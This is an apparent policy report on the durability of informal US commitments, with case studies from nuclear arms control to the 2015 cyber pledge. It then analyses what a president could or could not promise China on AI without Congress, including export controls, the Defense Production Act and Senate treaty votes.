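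Sokov and Potter estimate in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the two countries removed at least 25,000 weapons and dismantled most of them, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. American officials took until 2003 to finish. Neither Bill Clinton, the Democrat who succeeded Bush, nor the Republican president after him stopped the work.

Both governments already wanted to get rid of these weapons. The Soviet state was collapsing, and an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of its warheads. In Washington, the first draft from the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further than Bush did. It would have eliminated nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads instead. Because the generals and admirals favoured the cuts, a later president had little reason to reverse them.

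The lack of a text caused trouble later. Bush had said that some naval weapons would go into "central storage", which the Americans took to mean places far from the bases where ships and aircraft operated. The Russians took it to mean any store run by the Defence Ministry's nuclear department, including stores at naval bases. The two sides held no inspections and never exchanged starting figures, so when Russia announced that it had cut its stock by 75%, outsiders could not tell what the figure meant. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but Washington was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon broke up.

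Russia said in October 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives. Yet it apparently kept dismantling warheads for another two or three years, and in 2018 its Foreign Ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter conclude that the political climate affected the status of the promise but not the reductions.

Trachtenberg (2026) is more critical, arguing in *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* that Russia never kept its promise on ship-based weapons and citing the nuclear-capable cruise missiles on its warships today. Those missiles can also carry conventional warheads, and in 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to think that Russia had fitted nuclear ones, though they could not rule it out. The disagreement is hard to settle without inspections.

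The United States is now partly reversing its withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) traces the naval missile through six presidencies. The Navy had removed it from ships by mid-1992 and retired it in 2013, on Barack Obama's recommendation. Trump proposed a new one in 2018. Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and then ordered the Pentagon to have it operational by 30 September 2034. The Navy also plans a class of battleships that would carry the new missile, though Congress would have to fund them and they would still have to be built. Arming surface ships with nuclear weapons would depart from decades of practice, as Axios noted in *Introducing Trump's puzzling nuclear-armed battleship* (2026).

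In this case a president wanted to stay closer to the 1991 promise and Congress stopped him, which counts against the view that Congress is the main source of stability. Physical steps also protect a promise. The deadline Congress set is sixteen years after Trump's proposal because the old missiles no longer exist and engineers have to build new ones. If the old missiles had been kept in storage, a president could have put them back on submarines far sooner.

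### No nuclear test explosions since 1992

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none afterwards. The halt began with a 1992 law, signed by President George H. W. Bush, that imposed a temporary moratorium and banned American underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea has tested several times since, so the condition for lifting the ban was met long ago.

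Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by a vote of 51 to 48. Presidents have continued to observe the US moratorium on nuclear testing as a matter of policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that Trump's 2018 review of nuclear policy and Biden's 2022 review affirmed the moratorium, though Trump's made an exception for tests needed to keep the arsenal safe and effective.

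The promise is partly a legal one. The treaty has never entered into force, but a country that signs a treaty has a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until the country makes clear that it won't join. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, applies this duty to the United States, China and Russia. But the duty is weak, because a president could end it by renouncing the signature.

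Self-interest explains more, because a president who keeps the promise not to test nuclear weapons protects an American advantage. American laboratories have more test data and better computer simulations than any other country's, and the energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that they see no need for explosive tests. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn the most.

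On 29 October 2025, Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to prepare options in case the Americans went ahead.

In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly setting off a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Beijing called this an outright lie. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but they were far weaker than a 500-tonne explosion, the smallest its instruments can reliably identify. On-site inspectors could investigate such a charge only if the treaty were in force. The lack of a binding agreement does damage here because Washington can cite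 a suspicion that nobody can check as grounds for testing.

The moratorium had nonetheless held as of late September 2026, and Trump had not repeated the threat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In January 2026, the world set a record for the longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that Trump would have to overcome substantial opposition from Congress and the public if he tried to test (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

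A president who ordered a nuclear test would also have to wait for it, because the government plans to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. An order given on 20 January 2029 might lead to a test in 2031 or early 2032, close to the end of the term. Much of that time is needed to comply with safety and environmental rules, which a president could waive by declaring a national emergency.

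### Two modest agreements that never went to the Senate

In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Such encounters were common because the two navies shadowed each other, and crews sometimes aimed guns at the other side's ships or flew low over them. Five years later, during Nixon's visit to Moscow, the US Navy secretary and the Soviet naval commander signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which was a binding executive agreement.

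The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by pointing weapons at each other's ships. Admirals from both sides would meet every year to review complaints. The agreement ran for three years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice, so every president since has been able to leave within a year.

No later president withdrew from the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two navies' annual meetings went ahead after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though they delayed one in 1985 after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Serious incidents became much rarer. But the agreement did not determine who could sail where, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over rights of passage.

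Naval officers ran the arrangement themselves, which probably helped it last. Sailors on both sides benefited from it every week at sea. A captain whose ship had nearly been rammed wanted the complaint to reach someone who could discipline the other captain, and an admiral could raise it without asking a foreign minister to make it a diplomatic issue.

The US–China science and technology agreement depends on similar habits. Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and agencies made dozens of narrower arrangements under it, on subjects from crop pests to earthquakes. A joint study of about 250,000 Chinese women helped show that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. Presidents of both parties, including Trump in 2018, renewed the agreement about every five years.

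By 2023 many Republicans in Congress wanted to let the US-China science and technology agreement expire, because they thought China had used joint research to strengthen its armed forces. Biden's officials extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated new terms. It lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December, five weeks before Biden left office, the two governments signed a five-year renewal, backdated to the day the agreement lapsed.

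The new version is narrower. It covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds rules on researchers' safety and access to data. Unless either government ends it sooner, it will expire in August 2029, giving the president who takes office that January seven months to decide whether to renew it.

### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

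In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States gave up little, since it said it did not steal for American companies anyway. China agreed to stop something that American prosecutors had accused its army of doing for years.

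Obama had leverage. His administration had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, and in the weeks before the summit it signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter before Xi arrived.

In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that computer break-ins by groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the drop began in mid-2014, a year before the promise, so the promise can't have started it.

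Other events may also explain some of the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Responsibility for hacking was also moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect, so part of the apparent decline may be intrusions that FireEye missed. The indictments and the threat of sanctions probably contributed too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the promise, which they helped to produce. The figures support, at most, the conclusion that the promise reinforced a decline already under way.

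The 2015 US-China commitment on cyber theft survived the change of president on paper. In October 2017 Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts said they would continue to carry it out. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside its terms. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries, and said the activity violated the commitment. The Chinese government denied the charge.

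By then the United States had imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods, so China had less to lose by breaking the promise. The officials had also stopped meeting about cybercrime. China seems to have broken this political commitment first, and a different American president might not have prevented that.

### Chinese officials often left the hotlines unanswered

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages on it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The United States and China have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Washington and Beijing have kept the equipment through several changes of president, but the lines have a poor record in crises.

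- **May 1999.** American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, in what Washington said was a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week.
- **April 2001.** An American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. For hours, the US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to answer.
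- **August 2022.** After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military meetings, and Chinese commanders did not return American calls.
- **February 2023.** An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call at once, and China's Defence Ministry refused.

Military contacts worked better in a crisis that developed slowly. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack. American intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Both calls went through, and China had a clear interest in hearing Milley's reassurance.

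Chinese officials have had reasons not to answer the hotline. Officers generally can't speak for the government until the leadership has decided on a position, which may take days. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China's coast. And Beijing often suspends military contact to show displeasure, so the channel is most likely to close when it would be useful.

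McGuire, who worked on China and AI policy in Biden's White House, suggests a deeper reason in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. American and Soviet leaders had frightened each other in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar. He doubts that Beijing would keep a serious promise on AI safety without more pressure. His historical point is plausible, but it rests on a single crisis, and Soviet leaders, unlike China's, also had a tradition of making treaties.

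The hotlines are directly relevant to the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, because a future president could keep the American end open and still get no answer from China.

### Which conditions seem to matter

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases. The entries below are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Promise | Cheap to keep | Benefits both sides | Routine use by officials | Support in both US parties | Hard to undo | Result |
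|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising Beijing, 1979 | Yes, after the first break with Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Kept |
| Reducing arms sales to Taiwan, 1982 | No | Mainly China | No | No | No | Wore away |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | At first | Yes | Mostly kept, now partly reversing |
| No nuclear test explosions, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Kept, under strain |
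| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Science agreement, 1979 | Yes | Yes, though disputed | Yes | Weakening | No | Kept in a narrower form |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Not for China | Mainly the US | Briefly | Yes | No | Wore away |
| US–China hotlines | Yes | Disputed by Beijing | Seldom | Yes | No | Equipment kept, calls often refused |

The best predictors of whether a promise lasted are how easy it was to keep and whether it benefited both sides. Every promise that governments kept met both conditions, and the two that eroded met neither. But these conditions can change. Washington saw joint science with China as a good deal when China was poor and as a risk once China had become a rival. Congress wanted the naval missile back after Russia had built new ones of its own.

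Routine use helps informal promises last when officials can act without political permission. Soviet and American admirals had that freedom, and they kept meeting through years when relations were bad. Chinese officers generally need permission, so a hotline that technicians test regularly may still fail in a crisis. The 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons lasted without any routine contact, perhaps because the two sides don't have to keep cooperating once a warhead is dismantled.

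Support from both American parties protects a promise only against American politics, as the cyber case shows. The testing moratorium suggests that the parties don't have to agree on a treaty's text for a promise to last. Most Republican senators voted against the test-ban treaty, but neither party made a serious effort to resume nuclear testing, and the moratorium depended on that narrower agreement.

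Promises were best protected where both sides took steps that are hard to undo. In the Iran nuclear deal, only Iran took such steps. A promise can last without them, as the naval agreement did, if a president would gain nothing by leaving.

These cases are a poor sample because historians remember the promises that lasted or failed publicly, and nobody has tracked what became of the hundreds of other joint statements. When governments have kept a promise, it is also easy to assume in hindsight that keeping it required little of them.

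The communiqués of 1979 and 1982 offer a somewhat fairer comparison, because both were informal texts with the same partner, three and a half years apart, and both concerned Taiwan. After Carter recognised Beijing, a later president could break the promise only by taking a dramatic step. Reagan's pledge to limit arms sales to Taiwan was easier to break, because each new request from Taiwan gave the president another occasion to do so, and Congress, the arms manufacturers and a statute all favoured the sale.

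## Which promises about AI could a president keep without Congress?

Without a new law, a president could keep talking to China about AI, staff an incident channel, keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and ease controls on chip exports. A president could also order limits on military AI, although a 1961 statute makes it hard to turn those limits into a binding obligation without Congress. A promise to stop American companies from training powerful models would be the hardest to keep, because no federal agency has clear authority to stop them.

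These differences depend on what the president promises Xi Jinping, because someone in the United States has to carry out the promise. Military officers must obey the president's lawful orders, but a company's engineers can continue their work unless a law gives the government power to stop them.

### A promise abroad creates little new power at home

In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. No statute authorised the seizure, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Courts have since relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

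- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president must rely on the Constitution alone, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result is hard to predict.
- **Congress has opposed the action.** The president wins only if the power is his alone, the test he would also face if he left NATO without approval.

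A president can sometimes carry out an international agreement when Congress has authorised only part of it. In January 1981, Jimmy Carter agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and move American companies' lawsuits against Iran to an international tribunal, in return for the release of 52 hostages. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it money, challenged the arrangement. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the transfer of assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets presidents control foreign property in a declared emergency. No statute specifically authorised Carter to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court allowed it because presidents had settled such claims since 1799 and Congress had accepted the practice. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

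In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that a president could not by himself turn an obligation under treaties that were not self-executing into domestic law. The International Court of Justice had told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation but did not require Texas to comply, and the state executed José Medellín in August 2008.

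A binding obligation gave Bush no power over Texas courts, so a political commitment to China would not give a president power over an AI company. Presidents also have no long practice of restricting companies' research under foreign agreements, so Carter's success would be a weak precedent for doing so.

### Talks and an incident channel

The president can conduct diplomacy without Congress's permission, using officials and money already available. Congress can try to interfere through the budget. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office joined talks with Chinese officials anyway, after the Justice Department advised that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the spending was illegal, but no court settled the disagreement.

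The White House can use an incident channel to warn Beijing about an accident at an American laboratory only if the laboratory reports it. Five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. These arrangements are voluntary. Federal criminal law also forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, so a warning might have to leave out technical details that Chinese engineers would find useful.

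A president could close the channel in a day, or leave it open and move its staff elsewhere. Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks failed mainly because diplomats and White House officials staffed them, rather than technical institutions. Putting the channel in a technical office might help, but such offices are not well protected from the White House either. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started, over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations.

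### Human control of nuclear weapons and military operations

The president commands the armed forces and is the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a president can keep a human in that decision without Congress. Joe Biden's administration adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, two years before he and Xi affirmed it in Lima.

Congress then put a related principle into law. On 23 December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed a defence authorisation act. Section 1638 of the act states as US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to Biden and Xi's position.

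The Lima statement and Section 1638 overlap only in part. The Lima statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the human action in Section 1638 comes mostly afterwards, when officers carry out the decision. A false missile warning from an AI system could shape the president's decision even if humans carried out every step of the launch. Section 1638 also covers the checks that confirm an order is genuine, which the Lima statement does not.

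Section 1638 is also weaker than an ordinary legal ban. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, shows that the section's official heading uses the term "sense of Congress", which means Congress's opinion. A new president could not repeal the section alone, but probably no one could sue a president who departed from it.

For conventional weapons, the main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The Defense Department issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, signed a revised version in January 2023. Under it, autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns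 that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive fits poorly with the Shenzhen understanding, which Scott Bessent described in three different ways. In his widest version, humans take part in every military decision, which the directive doesn't require. In his narrowest, a human helps launch any major operation. The directive doesn't regulate that decision because it covers weapons rather than war planning, but American practice already meets the narrow version whenever a president or commander orders the operation.

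Defence officials could replace the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by signing a new one, and the 2023 version lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Notice would help Congress object to a change, but it wouldn't keep the old rule in force. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would give parts of the directive the force of law and ban the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon.

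Private contracts have also limited how the Pentagon uses AI. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026). Under such contracts, the remaining limits come from statutes and from Pentagon policies, which the department can rewrite.

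### Limits on military AI systems

A president could go beyond promising human involvement and agree, for example, that neither country would deploy large swarms of autonomous attack drones. As commander-in-chief, the president could order the armed forces not to field them. Making the promise legally binding would be harder because of the 1961 arms control statute.

The statute *22 U.S.C. § 2573* (Counsel Stack) forbids using any act of Congress to "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". The only exceptions are an Article II treaty and further legislation. In effect, Congress has ruled out using old, general statutes to authorize a new arms agreement.

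Presidents have read "obligate" to mean "legally bind." Richard Nixon took his 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers to Congress, which approved it by joint resolution. When the agreement expired in October 1977, the Carter administration said it intended to keep observing the limits while talks continued, and Moscow made a matching statement. The administration argued that the statute did not apply because the U.S. declaration was not binding. George H. W. Bush also withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without seeking a vote.

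The same approach kept an informal limit in place through a change of president. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against Carter's unratified SALT II treaty, yet in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In May 1986 he announced that he would no longer be guided by the SALT limits, and American forces exceeded one of them that November. Reagan had kept the promise for more than five years in office despite disliking the treaty, but he could still end it without anyone's approval.

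The prohibition is harder to apply to AI than to missile launchers. The chapter defines arms control to include limits on "armaments of all kinds", according to Fedlexgraph's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. An autonomous attack drone would surely count as an armament, but a general-purpose model that helps officers plan supply routes might not, even if it gave an army a large advantage. A binding agreement to exchange accident reports would probably fall outside the prohibition, since reporting an accident doesn't reduce or limit any weapon.

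A president might argue that the statute restricts only actions taken under acts of Congress, and that the president can therefore still make a binding sole executive agreement under the Constitution. The statute's wording gives that argument some support. But if a court read the statute as a general prohibition, the president would be in Jackson's third category, and the Constitution gives Congress its own powers to raise and regulate the armed forces. A president who lacks the votes therefore has a legal reason to make a less formal political commitment, which avoids the dispute.

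Congress can also order the armed forces to keep a weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles every year since fiscal year 2017, and the latest defence act moved the requirement into the permanent legal code. If Congress set a similar minimum for autonomous drones, a president who had promised China fewer could not keep that promise without breaking the law. Even without a minimum, a 1974 budget law restricts a president's ability to refuse to spend money Congress has provided for a weapon.

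A new president could lift an order against autonomous drones on the first day in office. But if the Pentagon had never built the drones, fielding them would take longer, and that delay would protect China more than the order did.

### Restricting what private companies train

Joe Biden came closest to regulating AI training by presidential order. In October 2023, he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require AI companies to report on training, safety tests and the protection of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The order did not limit what companies could train. Donald Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it, and needed no notice period or vote to do so.

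In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring AI companies to report regularly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. If Biden had promised China information from those reports, the revocation would have removed the legal basis for collecting it. The department's AI Safety Institute, which got much of its work from the order, survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it had no power to require companies to provide information.

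Trump's executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but doesn't require it. Security agencies would use that time to test the models' hacking abilities. Asia Society describes federal powers to monitor frontier models, evaluate them or control their release as "basically non-existent". A president who wanted to stop a training run would have to find the power in a statute written for another purpose.

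The **Defense Production Act** lets the president collect information, put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Truman's government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium. A president might try to ration computing power similarly, by reserving data centres for defence work so that companies could not use them for a large training run.

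The Defense Production Act's conditions make it difficult for a president to use the law to keep computers idle because of a promise to Beijing. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Those conditions suit a government that needs more computing power, so it would be odd to invoke them to keep computers from being used.

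In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act for a different purpose: to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, thinks the government could reasonably argue that the act lets it obtain an existing model without contractual restrictions. Forcing the company to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the company might claim a free-speech right over its training decisions. Banning a training run seems even further from what Congress intended, although the allocation power is broadly worded and courts have rarely examined it.

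Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress extended it from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved the date only to 11 December. The accompanying stopgap spending act became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 would renew the act for five years but confine the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters.

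One part that does not expire may be more useful, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the participants some protection from antitrust law. Federal officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. If the leading AI companies were willing to pause together but feared an antitrust suit, a president might be able to help them. The government would first have to determine that there was a threat to national defence, and any company could still leave the agreement.

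The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets presidents "prevent or prohibit" many transactions, but only when the threat comes mainly from outside the United States and a foreign country or citizen has an interest in the property involved. If a Chinese company rented an American data centre to train a model, the president would have a plausible basis for blocking it. Both conditions would be hard to meet if an American company trained a model in Virginia with its own computers and staff, which is the activity China would most want limited.

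The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes a broad reading of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) riskier. Trump had used the statute's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In February, six justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no earlier president had used it for that purpose and that when Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it says so explicitly.

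The ruling leaves some room for a president. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that demanded "clear congressional authorization" for such an extraordinary power. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, and the three dissenters would have given presidents more latitude in foreign affairs. Roberts also relied on the Constitution's grant of the taxing power to Congress, but a ban on AI training is not a tax, and the statute includes the word "prohibit". Even so, at least six justices would probably be sceptical if a president used a law about foreign property to claim power over a major domestic industry.

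**Export controls.** In June 2026 the government used export controls to great effect, although its power to do so was uncertain. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals anywhere could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted selected partners from the Mythos restriction. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

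Lawyers doubted that Commerce had this authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that a bill to extend export law to remote access was still before Congress. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares the models to ordinary cloud services. A user receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, so it is a stretch to treat each exchange as a release of the technology. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

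The June letter restricted who could use finished models but didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would apply to the company's foreign employees, because giving them controlled technology counts as exporting it to their home countries. Commerce could therefore slow a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers, but a team of American citizens could continue its work.

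Together, these powers would let a president obtain information, delay a company and pressure it heavily. The president could not rely on them to keep a promise that no American company would train a model above a certain size. The president could try to persuade the companies to hold back, but that would work only if they all agreed and Beijing accepted an arrangement that any company could abandon.

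### Easing export controls

A promise to sell China more AI chips is much easier to carry out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad discretion over export licences, so the Commerce Department can approve a sale or loosen a rule without a vote in Congress. Congress granted that authority expressly, so the tariff ruling doesn't threaten it.

Commerce can reverse itself just as easily. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It can also change general rules quickly. In its last days in office, Biden's government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country and restricted the export of some model weights. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May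 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement, so the department did not have to wait for a formal repeal.

Trump's tariffs on China show how unstable a trade concession can be when a president alone controls it. In April 2025 he raised one set of duties from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day. The Supreme Court has since removed that power, but China has no similar protection against a sudden change in chip controls.

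The terms of a sale may also be open to legal challenge. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as Roberts mentioned in the tariff case, and the government's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue might count as such a tax. The government could argue that a negotiated payment isn't a tax. If it lost in court, it might have to approve the sales without the payment, or a president might withdraw the approval.

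China would keep any chips already delivered, whatever the next president did. It therefore has reason to prefer early deliveries to a long-term promise of licences, particularly if it has to limit its own AI development in return.

| Promise | Power available without a new law | Who can undo it | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold talks and run an incident channel | Diplomacy, with existing staff and money | The president or the department running it; Congress can try to cut funds | Within a day | Much of the information comes from companies voluntarily |
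| Keep human control of nuclear use | Command of the armed forces | The president, though only Congress can repeal its 2024 policy statement | Practice could change at once | Outsiders can't easily check |
| Involve humans in major military action | Command of the armed forces and Directive 3000.09 | The president or senior Pentagon officials | Within a day | The directive covers weapons, not war planning |
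| Limit military AI systems | Orders to the armed forces, if the promise is not binding | The president, or Congress by requiring the weapons | The order at once, new weapons more slowly | A binding and militarily significant limit needs a treaty or legislation |
| Restrict training by private companies | No clear power to ban it; voluntary agreements and pressure | Any participating company, a court or the president | Days to months | Existing statutes were written for other purposes |
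| Ease export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The president or Commerce, or Congress by statute | Hours for one company, longer for a general rule | Licences can disappear before delivery |

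## What would it take for Congress to back an AI agreement with China?

An AI treaty with China would need eleven Republican votes in the Senate that convenes in January 2027, even if every Democrat supported it. An agreement approved by ordinary statute would usually need four. Congress could also write the promised conduct into American law without approving any agreement. That would also take four Republican votes, but this option looks like the easiest of the three to pass because those Republicans would not have to trust Beijing or vote for a deal with it.

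### The votes for a treaty

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms and will have a caucus of 56, as Altimari and Lesniewski reported in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (2026). Republicans will hold the other 44 seats. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can defeat it. The Senate counts only those who vote, so if 94 senators vote, 63 votes would be enough.

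Four earlier votes give an idea of how many Republicans might support a disputed treaty. The last column assumes that all 56 Democrats vote yes and that Republicans split in the same proportion as in that row's vote.

| Treaty | Result | Votes needed | Republicans in favour | Total in the new Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48–51, rejected | 66 | 4 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26, approved | 65 | 13 | 70 |
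| UN disability convention, 2012 | 61–38, rejected | 66 | 8 | 63 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27, approved | 64 | 21 | 74 |

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is probably the closest comparison. Barack Obama signed it in April 2010, and the Senate consented that December, when Democrats held 58 seats. To win over Republicans, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain nuclear weapons. Republicans might ask for tighter chip controls in return for supporting an AI treaty, but Beijing would then have less reason to accept it.

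Opponents of the test ban doubted that the United States could detect small secret explosions, and senators would probably raise a similar objection to limits on AI. The Kigali Amendment won more support in the Senate, partly because American manufacturers wanted it.

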